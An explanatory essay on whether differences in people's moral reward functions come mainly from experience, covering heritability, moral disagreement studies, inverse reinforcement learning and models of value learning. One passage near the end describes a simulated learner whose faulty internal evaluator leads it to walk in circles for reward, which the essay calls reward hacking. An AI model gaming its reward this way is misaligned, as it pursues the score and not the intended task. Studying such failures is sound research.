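# Do differences in human moral reward functions come mainly from differences in experience?

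## What does it mean for people to have different moral reward functions?

People differ in what they find morally good or bad to do, see or even imagine. One person is distressed by the sight of a butcher's window, and another thinks defying a parent is worse than lying to a stranger. Researchers have long argued over how much of this variation comes from upbringing and how much from inborn temperament. Some now describe the debate in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act from rewards and penalties. In these terms, those who favor upbringing argue that a person learns their moral reward function from the data they encounter, and would have learned a different one with different parents, friends or newspapers.

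The claim that people's moral reward functions differ because their experiences differ is several hypotheses. Writers use "reward function" to mean more than one thing, and the claim usually includes the word "mainly", which has no fixed meaning until someone specifies a population.

### One broken promise

Suppose that Mira and Tom each promise to help an elderly stranger move his furniture on Saturday. On Friday, a friend offers each of them a concert ticket. Both accept and lie to the old man, messaging him that they are ill. He finds other help, and neither of them ever sees him again. Tom enjoys the concert. Mira feels rotten throughout, and a month later she still winces when she thinks of it.

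In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* is the rule that scores a learner's outcomes or thoughts as good or bad, and the learner learns from those scores. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation, action or plan will bring. In chess, the reward arrives only when somebody wins, but an experienced player feels terrible as soon as she loses her queen, because her estimate of the final result has dropped.

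Mira's bad evening might come from her value function. Perhaps a broken promise in her family led to a week of cold silence, and she learned to expect trouble after one, while Tom's parents shrugged broken promises off. Mira and Tom could then share a reward function that counts other people's displeasure as bad, and differ only in how much displeasure they expect. Or Mira may have been born with a stronger dislike of disappointing people. That would be a difference in the *innate reward function*, the part of the rule that comes from genes and development rather than learning. Pleasure in being approved of is probably part of it too. A third possibility, the closest to what people ordinarily call conscience, is that Mira has acquired an *internalised reward*, a learned evaluator that scores her own conduct when nobody else is there to praise or blame her.

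An observer could not tell these explanations apart from one Saturday, but Mira's discomfort should change differently over time depending on which is true. If it is only a forecast of trouble, it should fade after a run of broken promises that nobody discovers, since each uneventful week contradicts the forecast. If she has internalised the rule, every broken promise brings its own penalty even when nobody finds out, so there is no forecast for experience to contradict. Sotala (2016) draws a similar distinction in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. He calls a value intrinsic if a person would keep it even after losing the reward that first gave rise to it, and instrumental if it loses its appeal once it no longer leads to that reward.

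Theories of why people obey social norms differ in related ways. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) describe the influential theories in terms of reinforcement learning and ask which variables a norm might change to make people comply. Two people who both keep a promise may therefore have learned different things.

Reward and value can also conflict within one person. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug. Many people refuse to try it because their value function scores the plan of taking it badly, even though their reward function would score the experience well. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which Byrnes describes as in effect editing one's reward function to agree with one's value function. A man who would enjoy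 revenge but never takes it may be much like the people who refuse the drug, so we can't infer much about his reward function from his conduct alone.

### What data can and cannot change

*AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a 2021 conference poster by Butlin for people who want AI systems to learn what humans care about, defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values for the purpose of value learning. Butlin includes the word "innate" because learned values also shape later learning (someone who has come to love books will easily come to love a library). Without that word, the reward function would include everything a person has come to care about. Food, sex and some social interactions are rewards in his sense, and injury and illness are negative rewards. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships are not rewards in this sense, because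 people must learn to value them.

On this definition, the claim that people learn their reward functions from data is false by definition, because anything that comes from experience counts as a learned value instead. The claim can still be made about learned values, which Butlin thinks depend on a person's circumstances. Reward functions can also be innate and still differ between people. Byrnes remarks in the discussion under his essay that humans vary in how strong their different innate drives are, and two people with different drives could learn different values from identical data.

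Sotala focuses on how people learn values. He defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, and he thinks they do so through affect, a good or bad feeling that attaches to a concept and shifts with the context. Roughly, some events reward or punish a person directly, and the mind groups situations that lead to similar rewards into a concept. The concept takes on the feeling, and in time the person values it for its own sake. For example, a child who is treated warmly whenever she keeps her word comes to feel good about the idea of keeping one's word. Bad feelings can spread in the same way. Sotala observes that after an assault on a particular street, a person may feel fear at the mere thought of walking there again.

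If Sotala is right about what values are, data can change them. But he and Butlin disagree less than their definitions suggest. Both describe an innate starting point and a learned result, though Butlin's main term refers to the starting point and Sotala's to the result. Someone who calls moral reward functions innate and someone who calls them learned may therefore hold the same view of Mira. Neither definition settles where the differences between people come from. Sotala wants his framework to fit every kind of individual variation, and he allows that moral intuitions may differ because of culture or something else. He also concedes that the framework is not yet specific enough to make novel predictions.

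The line between an innate rule and learned values is sometimes hard to draw. Byrnes points out that people can get a reward just from thinking. For example, a woman might realise an hour after hearing a puzzling remark from somebody important that it was a compliment, and feel good at that moment. Genes could not have specified that remark, so presumably the innate part is something like "approval is good", and experience determines what counts as approval and whose approval matters. In Byrnes's own example, a man whose friends and idols like baggy jeans feels a little pride in wearing them, because imagining their reaction gives him a faint version of the reward for actually impressing them. With different friends, he would have felt that pride about skinny jeans instead.

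Whether data changed that man's reward function depends on what the term means, since his innate rule stayed the same but what he finds rewarding changed. Mira might have acquired her conscience in the same way, with promises in place of jeans. Byrnes offers this account as a hypothesis about the brain, without an experiment to back it, but it identifies internalised reward as the sense in which the claim about data is most interesting. The claim is false by definition for the innate rule and close to trivial for value functions in general, since they are learned. It could be true or false for internalised reward, where the answer matters.

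This assumes that people have reward functions, which Butlin gives reasons to doubt. Researchers widely accept that humans use several systems for learning values, and if those systems use different reward functions, nobody has a single one. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose, in which case people have no reward functions at all. Mira would still feel worse than Tom, and one could still ask why. But the doubt is a good reason to check what a study measures (a choice, a feeling, a judgement on a questionnaire) before treating the result as evidence about anyone's reward function.

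### What counts as data

*Data* here means everything a person learns from. It includes feedback on their own conduct, such as the thanks Mira got as a child for keeping her word and the silence when she did not. It also includes other people's conduct, even when nobody is addressing the learner. Sotala gives an example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In Orissa, in India, temples have zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may go into the inner sanctum. Children who spend years moving through such spaces may later find ideas of sacredness self-evident, even if they have never heard an argument for them.

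Testimony states a moral judgment outright, as when a grandmother says that a promise to a stranger binds as much as any other. Factual information contains no such judgment. If Mira learns that the old man had three grandsons waiting to help him, she may feel better about Saturday without caring any less about promises or strangers. Media can combine several of these influences. A documentary about slaughterhouses presents facts, shows other people's reactions, and often includes explicit moral judgments. If the film changes a viewer's opinion, we can't tell from that change alone which of these caused it, or whether the viewer now finds different things rewarding.

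The data a person learns from is a broad category, but it leaves out many causes that are not genetic. A head injury, an infection in the womb or chance in how a brain wires itself could alter a person's moral feelings without the person learning anything. So finding that genes account for less than half of some moral difference does not show that data account for the rest.

### A claim about a person and a claim about a population

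People who say that moral differences come from experience often conflate two claims. The counterfactual reading is that a particular person, Mira, would value other things if she had grown up in Tom's family or in another country. The variance reading is that most of the variation in some moral value within a population, such as adults in Sweden today, comes from differences in their experiences.

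Neither claim implies the other. Nearly every adult in Stockholm finds slavery abhorrent, and most of them presumably would not if they had grown up in a Roman senator's house, which is a very strong form of the counterfactual claim. Yet learning that slavery is wrong explains almost none of the variation among people in Stockholm, because nearly all of them have learned it, and the remaining differences in how strongly they feel could be largely genetic. Conversely, imagine a village of clones whose moral values differ only because of what each has learned. Experience explains all of the variation there, but if no available upbringing would change anyone's values more than slightly, it would be odd to say that a clone would have been a morally different person if raised next door. Byrnes, in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, holds both that genes significantly predict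 personality and that people learn their goals and preferences within a lifetime, a combination that theorists dispute.

The two readings need different evidence. To test the counterfactual one, researchers must compare similar people who have different experiences, such as children assigned to a school programme by lottery, babies adopted from abroad, or adults paid to change their source of news. A good experiment of this kind can establish the claim for the experience it tests, at roughly the dose it tests. It is weak evidence of how much that experience contributes to existing differences, which also depends on how unevenly people receive it in ordinary life. An experiment that finds no effect is also limited evidence, because six weeks of unfamiliar television is a much smaller change in experience than a different childhood.

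Answering the question under the variance reading requires a representative sample of people as they are, a way to separate genetic from other differences (such as comparing identical with fraternal twins), and ideally a direct measure of what each person has experienced. Even if the study were perfect, the results would apply only to the population it sampled.

### Why "mainly" depends on the population

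The usual statistic is *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. Gamma and Liebrenz point out in *Rethinking heritability* that the word is used for two markedly different concepts, both the ratio of variances that behavioural geneticists use and a more common biological notion. People easily mistake the ratio for a measure of how far genes, as opposed to experience, produce the trait in each person.

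Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that no trait has one true heritability for researchers to discover. They use skin cancer as an example. Genes for pale skin should matter most where the sun is strong and nobody wears sunscreen. As more people wear sunscreen, those genes have less effect on who gets skin cancer, so its heritability should fall even though nobody's genes have changed. This is a prediction, and they know of no study that has tested it for skin cancer.

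An invented example shows how large the effect could be for a moral value. Take two societies of equal size, and score everybody on how much it matters to them to keep a promise to a stranger. Within each society the scores have a variance of 1, and genetic differences account for 0.4 of it, so heritability is 40% in both. Now suppose that the two averages differ by 2, and that the whole gap comes from experience, because one society drills promise-keeping into its children and the other does not. A researcher who pools the two populations finds that each society's average lies 1 away from the overall average, which adds 1² to the variance:

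pooled variance = 1 + (2/2)² = 2

genetic share = 0.4 / 2 = 20%

The genetic share has halved only because the sample now includes both societies. With a gap of 1 it would have been 32%, and with a gap of 4 only 8%. These figures assume that the two societies have the same genetic make-up for this trait, and that the effects of genes and experience add up. The share can also rise. If one of the societies gave its children nearly identical upbringings, and so cut its non-genetic variance from 0.6 to 0.1, heritability there would rise from 40% to 80%, even though genes had the same effect as before.

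The remaining 80% of the pooled variance has two parts. The gap between the societies makes up 50% of the total, and we assumed in the example that this gap comes from experience. The other 30% is non-genetic variation within the societies, which includes chance and measurement error. Data therefore account for at least half of the variance in the pooled population, but within either society they could account for anywhere from 0% to 60%.

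The counterfactual answer stays the same. A baby who moves from the low-scoring society to the high-scoring one will end up 2 points (two standard deviations) higher on average, even if heritability within each society is 100%.

Waring, Wood and Xue (2021), in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, credit Uchiyama and colleagues with revealing that measured heritability depends on cultural differences between groups. Real populations lack the invented population's clear boundary. Uchiyama and colleagues add that it is not obvious how to define a single society when measuring heritability, since countries also have cultural divisions within them. Studying twins from one country's middle class and studying a sample of all humanity could give opposite answers to whether moral differences come mainly from experience, and both could be correct.

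## When people disagree, do they value different things or believe different facts?

Researchers mostly record what people do and what they call right or wrong, both of which depend on factual beliefs as well as values. Two people with the same moral reward function can therefore disagree because they have learned different facts. People whose reward functions differ can also happen to agree.

### Ann and Bea

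Suppose that Ann and Bea can each help a stranger at some cost to themselves. Ann gives his benefit a *moral weight* of 0.5, which means that one unit of welfare for him counts half as much in her choices as one unit for herself. She thinks her gift will bring him 10 units. Bea's weight is 1, so his welfare matters to her as much as her own, but she has read that charities waste half of what people give, and she expects only 5 units. Each woman will give up as much as the expected benefit multiplied by her weight:

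Ann: 0.5 × 10 = 5

Bea: 1 × 5 = 5

An onlooker would call them equally generous. Then both learn from a source they trust that the benefit is really 10. Ann already believed this, so she still gives up to 5. Bea now gives up to 10. Their weights differed from the start, but an onlooker couldn't have seen this until they agreed about the benefit.

Bea also disagrees with her past self. Last week she would have called a sacrifice of 8 units for this stranger foolish, and now she thinks it is right. She values strangers exactly as much as before, but new data changed one of her beliefs, and that changed her verdict. A newspaper article that doubles its readers' donations may likewise change only their beliefs.

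The test works only if the two women believe the same thing after hearing the news. If Bea partly doubts the source and believes the figure is 7, she will give up to 7, and an observer who assumes she believed the reported figure of 10 will calculate her weight as 0.7 instead of 1.

Predicting someone else's moral judgment also requires considering both what that person knows and how they weigh that information. Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, built this distinction into a task for preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders, who heard stories about a little boy misbehaving and were asked what another person would think of him.

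### Explaining disagreement by facts

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that apparent differences in values often come from differences in how people understand a situation. His example was money-lending, as Ragsdale recounts in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*. In biblical times, charging interest on a loan was the sin of usury, and today hardly anyone objects to it. Duncker attributed this change to differences in why people borrowed. Borrowers in the ancient world were usually in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, a borrower typically uses the loan to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to take a share. Duncker concluded that there are "two different meanings of money-lending each of which receives its specific valuation".

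In 1952, the social psychologist Solomon Asch argued that to show two groups have different values, researchers must show that the groups still disagree when they understand the situation in the same way. Finding a practice that one group praises and the other condemns is not enough.

Moral questionnaires rarely meet this standard. Ragsdale gives the example of the Rokeach Value Survey, in which people rank terms such as "equality" by importance, on the assumption that the terms mean the same to everyone. In a 1985 study he asked people to explain the values they had ranked, and found that the meaning tended to vary with the rank. A person who ranked equality first, for example, meant something very different by it than a person who ranked it last. This is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons of rankings, but it does not show that the differences in meaning caused the differences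 in rank. Someone may think of equality as enforced sameness because she already dislikes it.

Duncker's argument is also hard to disprove, because no two societies understand a practice in exactly the same way. A defender could always find some difference in meaning and attribute the disagreement to it. Researchers can test the hypothesis only by naming the relevant belief in advance and checking whether changing it changes the moral verdict.

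Developmental psychologists have studied *informational assumptions*, the factual beliefs people rely on when they make a moral judgment. For example, two adults who care equally about a boy may disagree about whether his father should spank him because one thinks spanking teaches children to behave and the other thinks it only frightens them. In 1991, Cecilia Wainryb varied the assumptions behind similar moral situations and found that people's judgments tended to shift with them. The same year, Elliot Turiel and colleagues studied contested issues such as abortion and linked young people's judgments to their assumptions about, for example, when a human life begins.

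An experiment like Wainryb's is good evidence that beliefs can change moral judgments, but much weaker evidence that they explain most real disagreements, because the experimenter chooses which assumption to vary and by how much. Some of the assumptions are also only partly factual. Two people could agree about every detail of fetal development and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. If "person" means "a being whose life we must protect", their disagreement is moral, and a psychologist who treats it as factual has assumed an answer to the question being studied.

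### Disagreement that survives shared facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for moral differences that no difference in factual belief could explain, and in 1954 he published a study of the Hopi of the American Southwest. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them on a string as pets. The children played with the birds roughly, and most of the birds soon died. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected to this. Many white Americans would have objected, and Brandt tried hard to find a belief that could account for the difference. But his informants did not think that birds could not feel pain, or that animals who suffered would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude.

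Brandt also reported that the Hopi saw animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. This makes their indifference to the birds more puzzling, because it can't be explained by saying that they thought of the birds as mere things. But it also means that the two groups thought of animals differently, and Duncker would have wanted to know what this closeness meant to the Hopi. Brandt cautioned that fieldwork of this kind cannot support confident conclusions, and Michele Moody-Adams published a critique of his study in 1997.

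A more recent case comes from the United States, where the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) argued that many white Southerners belong to a *culture of honour*, in which a man has to answer an insult with violence or lose his reputation. In their surveys, white Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to call violence "extremely justified" as a response to various affronts. Nisbett and Cohen also sent employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée, and in others he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Southern employers answered the killer more sympathetically than Northern employers did, but employers in both regions treated the thief alike. In a laboratory experiment at the University of Michigan, a stranger bumped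 into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Cortisol and testosterone, hormones associated with stress and aggression, rose much more in the Southerners than in the Northerners.

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) took this as evidence of a moral disagreement that would persist among rational, impartial and fully informed people. According to Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014), they argued that Northerners and Southerners do not seem to disagree about what counts as an insult or hold different religious beliefs that are relevant, and that Southerners hardly profit from being quick to fight.

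Southerners and Northerners might well hold different factual beliefs about what happens to a man who lets an insult pass. Nisbett and Cohen trace the honour code to herders whose animals were easy to steal, and who deterred thieves by being known for retaliation. If a Southerner still expects others to bully a man who backs down, he may endorse violence for reasons that a Northerner would accept if he shared the expectation. The laboratory result is harder to explain this way, since the students were in Michigan and the stranger posed no lasting threat. But we cannot tell from a hormone level whether a student has learned to expect humiliation or has a reward function that scores the insult itself as bad, and we had the same difficulty with Mira's broken promise.

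Other critics doubt that the regions disagree about what is permissible. Fitzpatrick cites Leiter (2008) and Fraser and Hauser (2010) as suggesting that Southerners may just be more willing to forgive violence, or may differ only in how permissible they think it is. Either possibility would weaken the philosophical argument, but it matters less for whether reward functions differ, because a greater willingness to forgive could itself reflect a difference in values.

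Doris and his colleagues also cite an unpublished study in which researchers asked directly about the facts. Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, but the townspeople will riot and kill many people unless somebody is punished at once, so the authorities frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether riots would cause suffering.

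This resembles the moment when Ann and Bea both learn that the benefit is 10, though imperfectly, because students who agree about the suffering could still disagree about whether the trick would stay secret or how it would affect people's trust in the courts. Fitzpatrick replies that the groups share their core values. Both seem to care about individual liberty and harmony in the community, but they trade them off differently. If Fitzpatrick is right, the students' reward functions may contain the same values with different weights.

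These differences need not be innate. Nisbett and Cohen report evidence that parents help pass the honour code on to their children. If they do, a disagreement that remains when people agree on the facts could come entirely from experience.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a reward function

So far, the difficulty has been to find out what people believe. But even someone who knew all of Ann's beliefs could not read her values off her conduct, since people do not always act well on their values. Perhaps Ann gives a stranger's welfare a weight of 1, like Bea, but flinches at parting with money and always stops at half of what her values recommend:

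1 × 10 × ½ = 5

This Ann behaves exactly like the one with a weight of 0.5. Telling her the true benefit does not help, because she already knows it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They were writing about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a researcher or a machine infers the reward function that would best explain observed behaviour. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, and a *planner* p that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. If π is the person's *policy*, meaning what they would do in every situation, then a pair explains the person's behaviour when

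p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π for every reward function always satisfies the equation. Ann might care about nothing and have a planner that makes her give up to 5 anyway. Or she might get a reward of 1 for each thing she actually does and 0 for everything else, and always choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Or she might hate everything she does and always choose the action she likes least.

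The paper's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that explains Ann's behaviour also contains a description of that behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each absurd pair consists of the behaviour plus an instruction or two, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

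A sensible explanation of someone's behavior can also be reversed and still fit. Suppose Ann wants to help strangers and is fairly competent at getting what she wants. If we negate both her planner and her reward function, we get an Ann who wants the opposite but chooses actions that work against what she wants. Both descriptions predict the same behavior, and they are almost equally long.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person would be longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Watching Ann for longer would not help, because the ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation.

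People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they cannot have learned from observing behaviour alone. But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller (1984), who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same conduct. One person's account of another's values therefore also contains information about the person giving it. Anyone who infers reward functions from the behaviour of two cultural groups also has to assume something about how each group plans. Otherwise, they may mistake a difference in planning for a difference in values.

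Further evidence can narrow the choice a great deal if we make the modest assumptions that Ann is roughly competent and does not secretly aim at the opposite of what she wants. Researchers can change the facts she believes, as in the original example, and vary the price of helping. They can make the gift anonymous to see how much of her generosity was concern for her reputation, and ask her separately what she expects the gift to achieve. They can also show her what she did and ask whether it was a mistake. If she wishes she had given 10 and is relieved when a standing order does it for her, she probably flinches at parting with money. If she thinks 5 was right and cancels the order, a weight of 0.5 looks more likely.

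Asking her also requires assuming that her considered judgment is more reliable than her conduct. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on how an AI system might learn what humans care about, one participant considers a model in which people can be mistaken in anything they do but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. Another replies that he is almost certainly mistaken about that too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can affect how people assess their own values. Brain and hormone measurements add information, but somebody still has to decide which signal counts as a reward.

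### Would people agree if they thought it through?

If people can be mistaken about their own values, some disagreements that look like differences in values may come from those mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, defended a view of this kind in 2008. He thinks a person's morality is more like a procedure than a list of verdicts, and that people can be wrong about its result, just as someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can get a sum wrong.

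Yudkowsky's example is Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. He may be confused about consciousness, or may never have heard an argument that would convince him. Or perhaps he had a Christian upbringing and has since decided that it should not influence him, but it still does without his noticing. In that last case, Bob's experience explains his verdict, and the verdict is an error by his own standards. If Yudkowsky is right about people like Bob, then different upbringings often lead people to make different mistakes about values they share.

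Yudkowsky accepts that one could build minds with any goals, and that two such minds might have nothing to argue about. He thinks it is extreme to say this about another human being. He suggests that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with everyone else if, when fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about people. This possibility is a reason to be slow to give up on an argument, but it is not evidence that most psychopaths would take the pill, or that Ann's weight would rise to match Bea's if Ann thought for long enough.

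Philosophers have argued about the same question because it bears on *moral realism*, the view that there are objective moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement *radical* if it would persist in the best circumstances that human inquirers could hope to reach. Brandt, Doris and Plakias think some actual disagreements are probably radical. Leiter thinks the best evidence comes from philosophers, who still disagree even though they come closest to ideal conditions. Derek Parfit was more hopeful about agreement, and pointed out that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time.

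Fitzpatrick raises a different objection to the evidence from Southerners and students. On a popular view in psychology, most moral judgments are quick intuitions rather than the result of reasoning, and people who have never tried to make their intuitions consistent are far from ideal conditions. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence of what they would think after reflection. This seems right, but it doesn't show that they would agree. It is also unclear how much reflection would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the available descriptions of the method are vague. That makes it hard to tell whether anyone has applied it competently, so confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical seem premature.

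Reflection also depends on more data, including the arguments a person encounters. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggests that a person's considered goals may depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they hear. Another finds it trivially true that he might have had different values if he had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer, but he hopes that the order of arguments alone would rarely make him stop caring about something that now matters deeply to him. If that hope is mistaken, there may be no single answer to what Ann would value after ideal reflection. Her weight could end up at 0.5 or at 1 depending on which arguments she heard first, even if she and Bea agreed on every fact about the stranger.

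## How can experience change what a person finds morally rewarding?

Suppose Mira did get her conscience from her upbringing. Each time her parents thanked her for keeping her word, or went quiet when she broke it, something in her must have changed, and the change must have lasted into adulthood. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several mechanisms that could produce such lasting changes. They differ in what the learner takes in and what she retains, but all of them need something innate to get started.

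### Learning from surprise

The simplest mechanism relies on *prediction errors*, the differences between the rewards a learner gets and the rewards she expected. Take a small girl who has never shared her sweets and expects nothing from doing so. Let w be the reward she expects from sharing and r the reward she gets. Each time she shares, she updates her expectation:

w ← w + 0.2(r − w)

The 0.2 is her *learning rate*, the fraction of each surprise that she carries over into her expectation. If her parents always praise her, and praise is worth 1 to her, the first occasion surprises her by 1 and raises w from 0 to 0.2. The second surprises her by only 0.8 and raises w to 0.36. After five occasions w is about 0.67, and after n occasions it is

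w = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

If her cousin's parents praise sharing only every other time, his expectation will end up hovering around 0.5.

Each child stores only one number for sharing and no record of the individual occasions. The children do need to recognise a new situation as a case of sharing. Their innate reward function must also already score praise as good, because they can't learn that through the rule. The rule isn't specific to sharing, so parents who praised their daughter for hitting back would teach her to expect 0.67 from hitting back.

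Different homes could easily produce different behavior in this way without changing the girl's reward function, because w is only a forecast of reward and belongs to her value function. If her parents stop praising her, r drops to 0, and after five unpraised occasions w falls from 0.67 to about 0.22. A person whose kindness worked like this would lose most of it soon after leaving home, unless other people kept praising it.

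### Learning to avoid harming someone

The girl's rule is an example of *model-free* learning, in which a person raises or lowers the value of an action according to how it turned out, without considering why. In *model-based* learning, a person keeps a picture of how actions lead to outcomes and uses it to plan. Suppose a boy lends his bike to a friend, who hits a pothole and breaks her wrist. With model-free learning, he will be uneasy about lending his bike again, whereas with model-based learning he will blame the pothole and lend the bike to the next person who asks.

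Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, tested which kind of learning people rely on when their mistakes hurt somebody else. They analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people, who tried to avoid moderately painful electric shocks for themselves in some blocks and for a stranger in others. In each round, participants first chose between two pictures. One usually led to a blue zone and the other to a yellow zone, but about 30% of the time the choice led to the opposite zone. There they chose between two more pictures, and the outcome was either a shock or no shock. The chance of a shock behind each picture drifted, so participants had to keep learning. At the end, the experimenters actually delivered a tenth of the accumulated shocks.

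The unusual rounds separate the two kinds of learning. A participant might pick the picture that usually leads to blue, but land in yellow by bad luck and cause a shock. A model-free learner will avoid that picture next time, because choosing it led to a shock. A model-based learner will choose it again, because it is still the best way to stay out of yellow.

The participants used both strategies, but they were more model-free when the shocks were for the stranger. Lockwood and colleagues estimated a weight ω, which is 1 for a purely model-based learner and 0 for a purely model-free one. It was 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger. The difference arose because people were more likely to abandon their first choice after shocking the stranger than after shocking themselves, whether or not that choice usually led to the zone where the shock happened.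 This didn't reduce the number of shocks the stranger received overall, since both strategies lead to about the same number in this task.

Brain scans during the task suggested that participants learned about the stranger's shocks and their own through a shared process, with some differences. Activity in the ventral striatum, which earlier studies had linked to learning from reward, followed prediction errors about both in much the same way. A cluster in the thalamus, a region involved in processing pain, responded differently to the two kinds of error.

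Lockwood and colleagues think it unlikely that people simply put less effort into thinking on a stranger's behalf, though they don't rule it out. A lack of effort should also have shown up after rounds without a shock, but in those cases people chose in much the same way for the stranger as for themselves. The difference was modest and the study had only 36 people, so the result needs replication.

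The participants were learning which pictures led to shocks. They seem to have already minded the stranger's shocks, since they rated those shocks as just as unpleasant as their own. So the experiment is good evidence that people use ordinary reinforcement learning to avoid harming others, but not that learning made them care about harm in the first place.

Lockwood and colleagues suggest how such learning could shape a person's morality over a lifetime. Someone who keeps assigning bad values to harmful actions may eventually stop considering them, even when the harm would do good, as when a surgeon cuts a patient open to remove a tumour. People with different histories might therefore find different actions unthinkable, even if they were born with the same dislike of other people's pain. In an exploratory analysis, participants who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several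 also tended to be more model-free when choosing for the stranger (r = 0.37). This correlation fits the idea, but it would also fit an inborn difference in how people learn.

### When nobody is there to praise

A forecast of praise fades when the praise stops, but a conscience often does not. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that children learn to predict their caregiver's rewards and then give those rewards to themselves. They tested the idea on simulated learners. Each learner moves around a grid of 25 squares, which contains a green square and three obstacles in random places. Every step forward costs 0.045, and a simulated caregiver pays the learner 0.4 for reaching the green square. Nothing else is good about the green square. A learner who gets there in four steps earns

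0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22

After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. The same trip now brings a loss of 0.18, and an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops making it.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner an internal evaluator, a neural network that takes a situation and an action and predicts how much the caregiver would reward it. The network trains on the caregiver's feedback while the caregiver is around. The learner's total reward is

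U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment (here, the penalty for moving), R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the internal reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent, so the internal reward replaces the caregiver's reward as soon as the caregiver leaves. With the internal reward, the learner kept reaching the green square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed.

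The learner now stores a way of scoring actions as well as a set of habits, which helps it in unfamiliar places. Some learners trained with one obstacle and then faced grids with five. Those that could keep learning from their internal reward did significantly better than those that had only their old habits, and not significantly worse than those that still got the caregiver's rewards. This is plausible because recognising a good outcome is easier than planning a route to it. Similarly, a woman who learned to value honesty at home may work out how to be honest in a job her parents knew nothing about.

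In another version, the caregiver rewards the learner only when someone else reaches the green square. A boulder blocks the other player's way, and the learner has to move it. Learners with an internal reward kept helping after the caregiver left, while those without one stopped.

The internal reward can also be learned incorrectly. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the learner collected more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less and less often. It walked in circles because its faulty evaluator gave this a high score. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a child is ready for independence when more feedback would improve the internal reward too little to justify giving it.

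Even frequent praise can teach the wrong lesson. A caregiver might praise the learner as soon as it moves the boulder, since it has then done its part to help. But a learner this simple would learn that moving boulders is good in itself. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for saying sorry could grow up to care more about apologies than about the people she has hurt.

The model assumes that the learner innately cares about social reward, because R_s is part of its utility, and that it innately treats the caregiver's absence as missing information. If it instead counted the absence as a reward of 0 and kept training its evaluator, it would unlearn the internal reward, just as the ordinary learner unlearned its habit. The formula implies that a parent who stays in the room but no longer reacts could undo a lesson that the child would have kept if the parent had left. Experiments would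 have to test whether children make this distinction.

If children do learn in this way, Mira's parents could have given her an internalised reward. Adults can also learn moral rules from feedback. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, people learned arbitrary rules unrelated to their existing moral strategies, and formed a dominant response within 30 trials. The researchers wanted to know whether people transfer such rules to settings without feedback, as they would have to if they had internalised them. But the researchers also find it plausible that people use whichever rules they learned most recently. If so, another 30 trials could replace a learned rule, and it would not be much like a conscience.

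### Working out what other people value

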